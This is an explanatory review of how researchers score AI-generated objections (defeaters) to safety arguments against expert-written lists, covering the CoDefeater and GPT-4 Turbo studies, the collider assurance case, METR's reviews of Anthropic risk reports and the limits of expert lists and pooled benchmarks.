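# Scoring AI-generated objections to safety arguments: matching expert findings and discovering new ones

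## Safety arguments, objections and expert lists

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of that argument, and reviewers spend much of their effort looking for defeaters. Researchers have begun to use AI systems for this search. They usually grade the results by counting how many objections from an expert's list the AI system reproduced. This method does not settle how to judge objections that the expert did not list.

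The United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The method has since spread to aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now write similar documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains eight numbered claims about the danger from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) and a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make one as rigorous for an AI model as for aviation or nuclear power.

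### What an assurance case contains

A claim is a statement that the system has some property. Evidence is what the developers offer to support it, such as test results or a design review. An inference is the step from the evidence to the claim, or from several smaller claims to a larger one.

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) work through a small case about a medical device whose users enter settings on a keypad. The main claim is that the developers have dealt with entry errors that the keypad's design might cause. Three smaller claims support it: users are unlikely to press several keys at once, the key markings are unambiguous, and a single press is unlikely to register twice. For the claim about markings, the developers offer a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors.

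The developers' diagram leaves out the inference that joins the three smaller claims to the main one, so it is easy to miss. The inference is that if the team has dealt with every keypad design error it identified, then it has dealt with entry errors due to keypad design. This inference fails if the team overlooked an error, even if everything it wrote about the other errors is true.

### Why reviewers look for defeaters

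People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Lutz and colleagues, 2024) gives the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as an example of where this confirmation bias can lead. It also mentions a major aviation accident that followed the failure of a system for warning of dangerously low altitude. Earlier researchers traced that failure to incomplete and flawed reasoning in the safety case. Feakins and colleagues explain that safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely rubber-stamps a conclusion.

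The usual remedy is for developers to raise doubts about their own case deliberately and then investigate them, as Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) recommend in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. A reviewer attaches a doubt, called a defeater, to a particular part of the argument. It may start out as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until it is resolved, the claim it challenges and every claim that depends on that one, up to the top, count as unsupported. If investigation shows that the doubt is mistaken, the defeater is *refuted* and the argument stands as before. If the doubt proves right, the defeater is *sustained*, and the developers must change the argument, and possibly the system, or explicitly accept what remains as a tolerable risk.

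In their worked example, an electrician claims that a newly installed light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring are all OK. A reviewer objects that these checks are not enough, since any of the parts might work now but fail soon. The electrician's evidence was true, but the objection shows that "OK" had implicitly meant "OK today". The electrician has to add an argument about the future before anyone can accept the main claim.

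Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply the same rule to AI, treating a safety case as incomplete until the developers have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as residual doubt. Even a mistaken objection therefore creates work, because someone must refute it. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs include a related step. According to Bu Shuqing's news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a second team member writes an objections report looking for holes in the safety argument, and the training team has to respond.

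### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting

Goodenough and colleagues sort defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. The claim that the keypad markings are unambiguous can be used to illustrate each type.

- A **rebutting** defeater is a reason to think the claim itself false. An expert finds a marking that users could misread under certain operating conditions.
- An **undermining** defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The design that the experts reviewed is not the current design.
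- An **undercutting** defeater grants the evidence and attacks the inference. The logs are accurate and show no user errors, but there were too few trials for users to meet every situation in which a marking might confuse them.

Undercutting defeaters are especially important when the evidence for safety is that nobody found a problem. Feakins and colleagues complain that much of the writing on AI safety cases uses the argument that a model is safe to deploy because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at that point. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions its makers took throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the case. A reviewer can accept every test result in an AI safety case of this kind and still ask what the tests would have missed.

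Not everyone uses this vocabulary. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recognise only two kinds of defeater, and they use "undercutting" to mean that the evidence is too weak to justify the confidence the developers need. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used system for drawing these arguments as diagrams, also has two kinds, rebuttal and undercutting. An objection that Goodenough and colleagues would call undermining may therefore have another label elsewhere, and different labels don't show that two reviewers have raised different points.

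### Confidence as the removal of doubt

Goodenough and colleagues also use defeaters to define confidence in a claim. Their approach, which later work calls *eliminative argumentation*, goes back to Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that one establishes a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. If reviewers have identified *n* reasons to doubt a claim and eliminated *i* of them, confidence in the claim is *i*|*n*, read as "*i* out of *n*".

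Goodenough and colleagues identify six specific doubts for the keypad markings. The developers have eliminated four, so confidence is written as 4|6, which is not a fraction and does not mean that the claim has a two-in-three chance of being true. The other two doubts are that the people in the trials may have been unusual users and that they may have used the device under unusual conditions. Goodenough and colleagues care less about the total than about these remaining doubts, because the developers can use them to see what work is left. In their view, a successful test adds confidence only once somebody can name the doubt it removes.

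Bloomfield and colleagues are less enthusiastic about building a whole case by eliminative argument. A purely eliminative argument starts from the claim "the system is unsafe" and refutes every way that could be true. They prefer a positive argument for safety, with defeaters used to challenge it, though they accept that arguing from the negative side can help against complacency.

Either way, *n* includes only the doubts that someone thought of. A team that has eliminated all six doubts scores 6|6, which is total confidence on this scale, but a seventh good objection would change the score to 6|7 even if the device hadn't changed. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that further doubts can always be found, and write that in practice people stop when they judge that no further doubt is credible. An expert's list of defeaters therefore contains only the doubts that one person or team identified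 before stopping.

### Flaws in the argument and faults in the system

Feakins and colleagues use an international standard's definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm. Bloomfield and Rushby compare searching for hazards with searching for defeaters, because hazards threaten a system much as defeaters threaten an argument about it. But the two are different. A frayed cable is a hazard whether or not anyone has written a safety case, and someone has to replace it. If the tests cited in a safety case are badly chosen, the argument is flawed even when the machine is in perfect order, and fixing it takes better tests or a more modest claim.

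Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, notes that the presence of a hazard would contradict a claim of system safety, so a hazard can be the content of a rebutting defeater. Other objections name no hazard. Goodenough takes the claim that a system is acceptably reliable because static analysis (automatic inspection of program code without running it) found no coding errors. One could object that the analysts did not run the tool on all of the code, which undermines the evidence, or that static analysis does not detect timing errors, which undercuts the inference. Both objections concern what the developers are entitled to conclude, and both would hold even if the software were flawless.

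Published lists of defeaters often mix weaknesses in arguments with events and failures. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) distinguish defeaters, which they say target weaknesses in arguments, from the results of fault tree analysis, a method for tracing the events that can contribute to a hazard. Yet they also define defeaters as "any factors, conditions, or events" that weaken a safety claim, and one of their examples is a weather event, unexpected wind shear. They admit that several defeaters in the literature are too general to be useful and amount to "Unless it doesn't work." *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) has seven broad categories, one of which is logical fallacies. Fallacies mainly affect the argument itself, and the taxonomy describes them as subtle, implicit and difficult to identify, which may help explain why events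 and failures are so much easier to list.

A fault in a system is easily confused with a flaw in its safety argument. Gohar, Lutz and colleagues, who tested whether ChatGPT could find defeaters, used the claim that a small uncrewed aircraft has enough battery charge to complete its mission. One expert objection is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate, which would be a fault in the aircraft. If the developers used the monitor's reading as their evidence of sufficient charge, the objection also undermines that evidence. If they measured the charge with a separate instrument, the objection doesn't affect their evidence, and the fault is a matter for maintenance or for some other claim in the case.

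ChatGPT suggested that a failing onboard component might drain the battery unexpectedly. This event weakens the argument if the developers assumed normal power consumption throughout the flight, but much less if they had already allowed for such a drain.

When a list mixes component failures with objections to the safety argument itself, two AI systems with equal scores may have done quite different things. Someone who knows drones well could reproduce much of a list of component failures without ever seeing the safety case. They would have to read the argument to point out that the developers' test flights used an older model of battery.

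### Scoring objections against an expert's list

The expert's objections to the battery claim together form a *reference list*. Each objection the AI system raises is a *finding*, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the list includes the inaccurate battery monitor, and the AI system suggests that poorly calibrated sensors could misreport the remaining charge. A judge would probably call these the same objection, which makes the AI system's version a *matched finding*. If the system also suggests that strong headwinds could use up the charge, and the list has no matching objection, that suggestion is an *unlisted finding*.

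Researchers summarise the comparison in two numbers. *Recall against the list* is the share of the expert's objections that the AI system reproduced. *Precision against the list* is the share of the AI system's findings that match one of the expert's objections. If the expert listed five objections, and four of the AI system's eight findings each match a different one, recall is four out of five, or 80%, and precision is four out of eight, or 50%.

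The other four findings are hard to score. A finding is *valid* if it identifies a real weakness in the argument, and an unlisted finding may or may not be valid. If all four are wrong, half of the AI system's output wasted the reviewers' time. If all four are valid and the expert's own five objections are sound, none of it did, and the argument has at least nine real weaknesses. The expert found five of these and the AI system found eight. Recall against the list is 80% and precision is 50% in both cases.

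A finding that is missing from the expert's list is either an error or something the expert overlooked. Gohar, Lutz and colleagues saw both kinds in their experiment with ChatGPT. Some of its suggestions were far-fetched, such as defeaters due to budget constraints. Another was that the drone might have to dodge interference repeatedly, for example from attacking birds, and the researchers noted that birds attack drones quite often. A scorer who only compares findings with the list has to treat these suggestions the same way, because the expert had listed neither. To tell errors from oversights, someone has to judge each unlisted finding on its merits. This step, called *adjudication*, requires the same scarce expertise as writing the list.

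## Studies that scored AI objections against expert lists

Two studies from 2024 compared a language model's objections with defeaters that people had already written for real systems. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the scores don't show what current systems can do. The scoring problems the researchers ran into come from the method and would arise with any model.

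### ChatGPT and the collider list

The drone battery claim was the smaller of two test cases in *CoDefeater*. The larger was the assurance case for the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. This system monitors the accelerator's beams and dumps an unstable beam before it can damage the machine. The people who wrote the case had recorded their doubts in it, and Gohar, Lutz and their colleagues extracted 61 claims and the 103 defeaters attached to them. The drone case had 6 claims, for which a team member who knew the field independently supplied 20 defeaters.

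The researchers gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) one claim at a time and told it to act as an expert safety analyst and find all the unique defeaters. They gave it no worked examples, no description of the system, and none of the evidence or reasoning that surrounds a claim in an assurance case.

With this set-up, the study mainly tested rebutting defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. A model that sees only the claim about the drone's battery can offer little else, because it can't undermine evidence without knowing what the evidence is, or undercut an inference without seeing what the inference connects.

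Two of the researchers separately compared ChatGPT's answers with the experts' defeaters and coded each comparison as a complete match, a partial match or no match. Then they met to discuss their codes. If they still disagreed about whether a match was complete or partial, they recorded it as partial. They discarded the single case in which one saw a match and the other saw none.

They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

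κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The researchers got 0.81, which is high. They describe calculating it after the discussion, so it may overstate how well they agreed when working alone.

On both lists, ChatGPT fully matched more than half of the experts' defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17. The researchers put the missed share below 15%, and 17 would be more than 15% of the collider list alone, so the 17 must come from both lists together, or 14% of 123 defeaters. Recall is then about 86% if partial matches count and at most 53% if only full matches count, because partial matches make up at least a third of the total.

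### The objections ChatGPT missed

The researchers looked for a pattern in the 17 misses and found that ChatGPT did poorly on defeaters that challenge the claim's unstated assumptions.

In their example, controllers give or withdraw permission for the collider's beam. The claim states that the controllers will withdraw permission, and so trigger a dump, only if they detect the loss of a 10 MHz signal in one of two loops. This assumes that the 10 MHz signal is the right one to monitor. The expert asked whether it was, because a similar signal might make the controllers indicate that the beam had permission when it did not.

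Someone who accepts the claim's terms can still list many ways for the equipment to fail, such as a cut cable or a dead power supply. The expert doubts the reasoning behind the design, and that doubt would remain even if every component worked perfectly. Knowing how components usually fail doesn't help much in finding this kind of objection.

The pattern is plausible, but the researchers don't say how many of the 17 misses fit it or how many defeaters of the same kind ChatGPT found. If many of the listed defeaters challenged hidden assumptions and ChatGPT matched most of them, a few misses would not show that it finds this kind especially hard. Some of the misses may also have another explanation, because those defeaters required knowledge of the system that the researchers had not supplied. For example, a reviewer who has never seen the design of the signal loops has little reason to wonder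 whether they carry the right frequency.

### Five suggestions that were not on the list

The researchers also tested whether ChatGPT could find defeaters missing from the expert's list. They repeatedly asked it for more defeaters to the battery claims, and used only this case because they knew the field well enough to judge the answers. They accepted a suggestion if the expert had overlooked it and it "could reasonably be in the ground truth", meaning the expert's list.

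Five suggestions passed. Two were the failing component and the attacking birds described earlier. The others were an outside emergency that forces a longer flight, a missed waypoint that the pilot has to return to, and extra power drain from trying to recover a lost GPS signal.

If all five are valid, and the expert's 20 are too, the expert's list lacked a fifth of the 25 valid objections found in the exercise, a substantial gap for a list covering only six claims. But the researchers who judged the suggestions had also proposed the method, and they knew which suggestions came from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's five objections could also be counted as two, since two concern unexpected power use and the other three concern flights that turn out longer or harder than planned.

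The researchers mention that ChatGPT also produced redundant and far-fetched suggestions, but they never give the total, so nobody can compute precision. Half of the extra suggestions were worth having if ChatGPT made ten, but only one in twenty if it made a hundred. Safety engineers would need to know the total to decide whether to use such a tool. Other researchers have reported it. In a study by Viger, Murphy and colleagues, for example, the developers of two assurance cases confirmed 25% of 171 AI-generated defeaters.

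### GPT-4 Turbo under four prompts

*Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases* (Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, also 2024) gave a newer model more of the argument and used software for much of the scoring. Eight of its nine assurance case fragments came from the collider case that Gohar and Lutz had used, and the ninth came from an air traffic control case, where each aircraft in an airspace needs a unique radar code.

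Every prompt explained rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters and told the model to work through the fragment step by step. Some prompts also included a worked example, in which a faulty bulb defeats the claim that a light turns on, or a description of the system from the paper that had presented the case. The researchers used four kinds of prompt, with both additions, only the example, only the description, or neither.

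The researchers then compared the model's defeaters with the experts' in three ways. Fuzzy matching compares two texts as strings of characters and allows for small differences. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that two texts share. Cosine similarity turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. The researchers used it to approximate similarity of meaning. On all three measures, 1 is a perfect match.

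Two assessors, each with at least two years' experience of the notation, also rated how reasonable the model's defeaters were. Their scale ran from 1 for "totally reasonable" to 5 for "unreasonable", so low numbers are good. These are the averages over the nine fragments:

| What the prompt included | Fuzzy matching | BLEU | Cosine similarity | Reasonability (5 is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example, no system description | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 4.72 |
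| Example only | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| System description only | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| Example and system description | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 3.89 |

Adding the example to the bare prompt barely changed the fuzzy matching and cosine similarity scores, but the assessors' average rating rose from close to "unreasonable" to "moderately reasonable". Choosing a prompt by fuzzy matching would have meant picking the bare one, whose objections the assessors rated least reasonable.

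BLEU scores did differ between these two prompts. *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (Shahandashti, 2024), the master's thesis behind the study, reports the scores for each fragment. BLEU was higher with the example in eight fragments and the same in the ninth. But the prompt with both additions had the highest average BLEU score, even though the assessors rated it almost a full point worse than the prompt with the example alone.

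It isn't surprising that the measures' scores differed from the assessors' judgments, since "unless the beam loop is damaged" and "unless the beam loop is undamaged" are nearly the same text but have opposite meanings. A good objection also scores low if it is worded unusually or if the expert never thought of it. The measures can also give the same answer very different scores. For one collider fragment, with only the system description in the prompt, the answer scored 0.07 on fuzzy matching, which is almost no resemblance, but 0.74 on cosine similarity, the second-highest score with that prompt.

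### What nine fragments cannot show

The table is good evidence that similarity to an expert's wording is a poor substitute for judging an objection, but much weaker evidence that worked examples improve objections. When the prompt already contained a system description, adding the same example slightly lowered the assessors' average, from 4.00 to 3.89.

The effect of the system description is equally unclear. It made the objections more reasonable when added to the bare prompt, but less reasonable when added to the prompt with the example. Fuzzy matching and cosine similarity scores fell in both cases. Shahandashti suggests that the description may have been badly structured. Alternatively, the model may have produced more specific objections when given more information about the system, and the experts hadn't listed these. Nine fragments are too few to choose between these explanations.

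All four average ratings are consistent with exactly 18 ratings per prompt, one from each assessor for each fragment. If the assessors worked this way, they rated each fragment's defeaters as a batch, and an average of 2.94 could mean a set of middling objections or a mixture of excellent and useless ones. The study and the thesis don't give reasonability ratings for individual fragments, so readers can't check whether the example helped on every fragment or on only about half of them.

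The assessors' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54. The thesis gives the same averages but reports agreement as a Kendall correlation of 0.89. Both figures can be correct, because Kendall's correlation measures whether two raters rank the answers in the same order, so it can be high even if one rater consistently gives lower scores. A reader who saw only the 0.89 would think the ratings were more reliable than they are.

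The nine fragments contained only 20 expert defeaters, 18 of them from the collider case. Two of the 20 have identical wording, and another two are almost identical. Sixteen are rebutting defeaters, so the study provides little evidence about the other kinds. The labels are also doubtful, since one of the two "undercutting" defeaters reads "Unless communications between the subsystems fails", which describes a fault in the machine.

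### NASA's critique of replication checks

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a 2025 paper by NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman, found 14 works on the subject, eight of which described a test of whether the proposed use worked.

Some of these tests were quizzes about notation. The GPT-4 Turbo team ran one in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023), asking the model 22 questions, such as what types of defeater exist. Its answers averaged 1.40 on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), which the researchers compared to a grade of A. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers to such questions are in manuals available online. Later results support their objection. The same model's defeaters never averaged better than 2.94 for reasonability, so its accuracy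 on questions about notation evidently did not make it good at finding weaknesses.

Six of the works tested whether a model can reproduce something a human has already written. Graydon and Lehman call these tests *replication checks*. Their main example is recognisably *CoDefeater*, although they count 58 propositions in the collider argument and that paper lists 61 claims. They make three objections to replication checks.

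The model may be repeating its training data. The collider case and the air traffic control case both appeared in 2023, and Shahandashti and colleagues concede that GPT-4 Turbo may have seen them, since its training data also ran into 2023. They had converted the diagrams into a different textual format and argue that the model could not have seen most of the converted fragments. But if the model had learned the experts' objections, it could repeat them without recognising the format.

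This objection has less force against *CoDefeater*. The battery case was the team's own recent work, yet ChatGPT fully matched more than half of the defeaters in both the battery and collider cases. If it had only been reproducing the collider paper from memorized text, it should have done noticeably worse on the battery. However, twenty defeaters is a small sample, and information about drone battery problems is available elsewhere. Researchers need tests designed to measure how much of a score comes from memorization.

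The examples can also be criticized as small and drawn from academic papers, which leave out much of what real safety assurance involves. This is only partly fair to the collider case, which has about 500 elements, but nobody gave a model the whole case. Gohar and Lutz presented single claims, and two of the fragments in the GPT-4 Turbo study have just one expert defeater each. A safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. A reviewer can find some weaknesses only by comparing distant parts of such a case, for instance when a test report describes a version of the software that, according to a later chapter, the developers have replaced. Neither study could have shown whether a model can find such weaknesses.

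Graydon and Lehman also ask whether the experts' objections are worth reproducing. When an AI is scored on how well it matches an expert's list, it gets credit even for reproducing weak objections. Shahandashti wrote that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes failed to generate "the right number of defeaters", treating the expert's number as the right one. Graydon and Lehman question whether that number is right, asking "which is???". Their question is fair, because the length of a list mostly depends on when its writer stopped adding to it.

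Graydon and Lehman would also like to see language models compared with alternatives. If a model has learned common patterns of defeaters, engineers might benefit just as much from a checklist of those patterns. Neither 2024 study made this comparison, so it's hard to tell how impressive ChatGPT's score was. Obvious checklist entries such as "the sensor is wrong" and "the mission takes longer than planned" might by themselves match a fair part of the battery list. Graydon and Lehman also ask what listing equipment failures as defeaters adds to the safety analysis that engineers already do.

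They conclude that there is "no evidence" of an ability that generalises to full safety arguments in any field. This seems right about the tests they reviewed. They also argue that language models produce text without regard for its truth, and so will probably struggle with unusual cases. That is a prediction about the models, which have become far more capable since, and it needs separate testing. The objections to replication checks apply however good the model is.

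### Replication as a first screen

Replication checks take little work and help decide which systems deserve a more demanding trial. The expert's list already exists, and comparing two objections usually takes less expertise than deciding whether a new one is sound. If a system can't suggest that a battery gauge might be wrong, there is little reason to ask engineers to read the rest of its output. Memorised answers can make a high score uninformative, but a low score can still be useful, because a model that may have seen the answers and still can't reproduce them has failed an easy test.

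Gohar and Lutz present their study as preliminary and say that general conclusions will require larger studies with better models. Shahandashti and colleagues call the quality of their results "moderate".

But a first screen can also reject a useful system. A system that missed the expert's points but reliably found other valid ones would score near zero, even though an expert might want its help. The screen also saves work only if the matching takes little effort. Gohar and Lutz judged automatic measures unsuitable for such an open-ended task, so two people coded the answers by hand. The GPT-4 Turbo team used software, but two of its three measures could not distinguish objections that the assessors found unreasonable from ones they found moderately reasonable. A screen that relied on such crude matching could pass weak systems and reject useful ones.

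### The absence of newer results

Both teams made their prompts available, but no one appears to have published a rerun of either study with a 2025 or 2026 model. It is therefore unknown how a current model would score on these lists. A high score would also be harder to interpret now than in 2024, because the collider case has been public for about three years and newer models have had more opportunity to learn from it.

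*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed the GPT-4 defeaters from the earlier study by Viger and colleagues, which came from the collider case and a case about adaptive cruise control in cars. Two reviewers had separately rated how each defeater described the alleged flaw, where it lay in the argument and why it mattered, giving 0 for absent or non-compliant, 1 for generic, and 2 for specific and reasonable.

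For the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers gave the same rating 42 times out of 75 (56%). Both gave the top rating so often that chance alone would produce about 57% agreement, so kappa was −0.02, slightly worse than chance. The highest kappa for any part of either case was 0.44.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained software on the ratings the reviewers agreed on, hoping to make the assessment more objective. They then tried it on 42 cruise control defeaters, most of which the reviewers had rated differently. The software gave 40 of them the top rating for "why", while one reviewer had given that rating to 27 and the other to 22. If human or automatic raters differ this much over one model's objections, a rerun with a newer model could not reliably show whether the objections had improved.

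## What expert lists leave out and how they can be extended

Most of the expert defeaters in both 2024 studies came from the collider case, but the experts who wrote them did not work at CERN. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, describes how outside analysts wrote the case from public documents and what CERN's engineers changed when they read it.

### How analysts compiled the collider list

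Three of the four analysts worked for Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company that specialises in assurance cases, and the fourth was a doctoral student. The company had audited parts of the collider's machine protection system between 2009 and 2012, so the team already knew something about it. They based the case on published papers, technical reports and a dissertation. They spent about two weeks collecting and studying these documents and seven weeks writing, and then five other engineers reviewed the case for two weeks. The project took 91.9 working days in total.

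The case covers only damage from a stray beam. The analysts left out magnet quenches, in which a superconducting magnet suddenly stops superconducting, although the protection system guards against these too. They considered the main writing finished once every branch of the argument was detailed enough to link to evidence in CERN's documents. That is a sensible place to stop, but they may have had more doubts.

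The list also reflects the team's purpose, which was to record why the system's designers had been confident in it, so the team usually wrote down a doubt with its answer. They counted 105 defeaters (Gohar and Lutz extracted 103) and left only nine as unresolved risks. One defeater, for example, is that damage to the loop carrying the beam permit might block the signal to dump the beam. The answer is that there is a second loop, and that a broken loop itself triggers a dump. A model that generates this defeater matches an item on the list without finding a weakness in the finished case, and it could match most of the list this way.

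Much of the list also repeats what CERN had already published. After CERN's review, Viger and colleagues classed 104 defeaters as relevant. The public documents already dealt with 94 of these, at least in part (the paper gives 95, but its categories add up to 94). The other ten went beyond the documents.

### What CERN's engineers added

Three senior CERN experts attended a presentation of the case, then received the list of defeaters and permission to edit the argument. They confirmed all 102 defeaters that the analysts had considered relevant and identified six more that the analysts should have counted. Two of these were already on the list, but the analysts had dismissed them as irrelevant. Another three were in the case as claims, and CERN turned them into defeaters. The only entirely new one was that the beam loss monitors might process the beam's energy incorrectly.

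From these figures, the researchers calculated a precision of 102/102, or 1, and a recall of 102/(102 + 6), or 0.94. The denominator for recall includes only the doubts that the analysts or CERN's experts thought of, whereas *true recall* is the share of all valid objections that were found, counting any that nobody raised. If both groups had missed another 30 valid doubts, true recall would be 102/138, or 0.74.

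The experts had read the analysts' argument before they started, and people who begin from a well-organised argument tend to check its contents instead of looking for omissions. That may be why they added only one new defeater, but the list may also have been nearly complete. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It would have been more informative if CERN's experts had written their own list before seeing the case.

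The collider list is therefore a non-random sample of the valid objections. A team with access to internal test records, or one that CERN had hired to find flaws in the design, would have written a different list.

### Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

Reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, are the closest thing to an expert list for a frontier AI safety case. Some of these reviews could serve as partial reference lists.

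The most promising is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, so the review should contain objections that matter. However, METR (2026) published an original review and an updated one, the latter written in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's report. Anyone using the reviews for scoring would have to pair each with the right version of the report. Otherwise, an AI system could lose marks for failing to raise an objection that Anthropic had already answered.

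*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the August 2026 section, which contains eight numbered claims that would make it easier to attach each objection to a claim. But the reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing. An AI system that spent longer on the same report might well find valid objections that the reviewers had no time to look for.

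Reviewers with more access can write better objections, but those objections may be harder to use for scoring. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the following month, with redactions covering most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An AI system that sees only public documents can't reproduce an objection that depends on the redacted evidence.

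This problem would not affect every objection. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, the reviewers agree that catastrophic risk was low but think the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator could check whether an AI system raises the same doubt.

To build a list from these reviews, someone would have to split them into separate objections and remove those that depend on private information. They could then use the list to check whether an AI system finds what METR found. A finding missing from the list could still be correct, because METR's task was to judge whether Anthropic's conclusions hold, and a reviewer can do that without recording every flaw.

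### Expert lists can be wrong

The best measurements of errors in expert lists come from other fields. Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, studied peer reviews of 3,900 machine learning papers. They used language models to split the reviews into separate opinions and group those that made the same point. They then looked for points on which reviewers contradicted each other or the paper's authors rejected the criticism. To decide who was right, they used the meta-review, a summary in which a senior reviewer weighs the discussion.

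By this method, 76% of papers had received at least one incorrect criticism that the authors disputed, and 22% had received one that another reviewer contradicted. But the researchers judged only about 6% of the distinct points in the reviews incorrect, and removing these reduced the total from about 115,900 to 108,600. If expert lists of defeaters are similar, most will contain a mistake or two, but the great majority of items will be sound.

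These figures are rough. When doctoral students checked a sample of 50 papers, they agreed with only 67% of the labels for disputes between reviewers and authors, and with 50% for rejected papers. Deng and colleagues explain that the students tended to side with the reviewer when a meta-review was negative overall. The method also misses any incorrect criticism that nobody disputed.

The same study measured how much of a paper reviewers comment on. The researchers divided possible comments into 23 categories, such as the quality of the experiments or the clarity of the writing. One reviewer covered 5.1 categories on average, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.2, or 40%. When reviewers are silent about a category, a reader can't tell whether they found nothing wrong or never looked. The researchers therefore score an AI reviewer only in categories where a human commented. The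 AI is neither penalised nor credited for comments in other categories, but the human comments may still be incomplete within a category.

Experts also make mistakes on questions that have definite answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, using solutions supplied by experts. The researchers initially marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, all the disputed answers turned out to be right, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

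If reviewers check an expert list only where a model disagrees with it, they miss any mistakes the model and the expert share. This kind of check can therefore raise the model's score but not lower it.

A larger physics audit shows how misleading an uncorrected list can be. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports physicists' examination of 250 questions from four benchmarks. According to the original scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every attempt at these questions. The physicists found that the question or the reference answer was flawed in 143 cases, and that the scoring software had rejected a correct answer in another 95. The model was at fault in only 12. The physicists looked only at apparent failures, so these proportions don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. But on one of the four, the physics part of Humanity's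 Last Exam, they found flaws in at least 86 of 202 questions.

Physicists can settle such disputes by redoing the calculation, but often no calculation can show whether an objection to a safety argument is sound. Mistakes in a list of defeaters may therefore be harder to detect.

### Pooling findings from several reviewers

An evaluator can make a list more complete by *pooling*, which means merging findings from several people or systems and having experts judge each one. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this in five steps for code review, in which programmers look for problems in a proposed change to a program.

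1. They chose 200 proposed changes from 50 popular open-source projects. A language model condensed the programmers' discussions of these changes into 391 comments, each stating a confirmed problem.
2. Six language models reviewed the same changes, using two different review programs.
3. Another language model compared comments about the same piece of code and removed duplicates. It judged each pair five times, and the majority decided.
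4. Eighty software engineers checked the comments, including 2,145 from the models. Two engineers judged each comment independently, and a core team of six settled disagreements.
5. The researchers added the 1,114 model comments that passed to the 391 human ones, for a total of 1,505.

The list had almost quadrupled, and roughly three-quarters of it was missing from the original human reviews. The reviewers may have noticed some of these issues and decided not to mention them. Of the 1,505 comments, 626 concern readability and ease of maintenance, which a busy programmer might not bother to bring up. One, for example, suggests adding a note to explain why a function is empty.

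The pool is also far from complete. Of its items, 1,027 were each found by only one model, only 11 were found by three, and none by more than three. With so little overlap, another model would probably add many more valid comments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a comprehensive list remains out of reach.

### Scoring models that helped to build the list

Zhang and colleagues then scored five models against the new list, which all five had helped to build. This could give them an unfair advantage over outside models. A contributor that repeats its earlier points will match the list, whereas an outside model may raise equally good points that nobody has judged or added.

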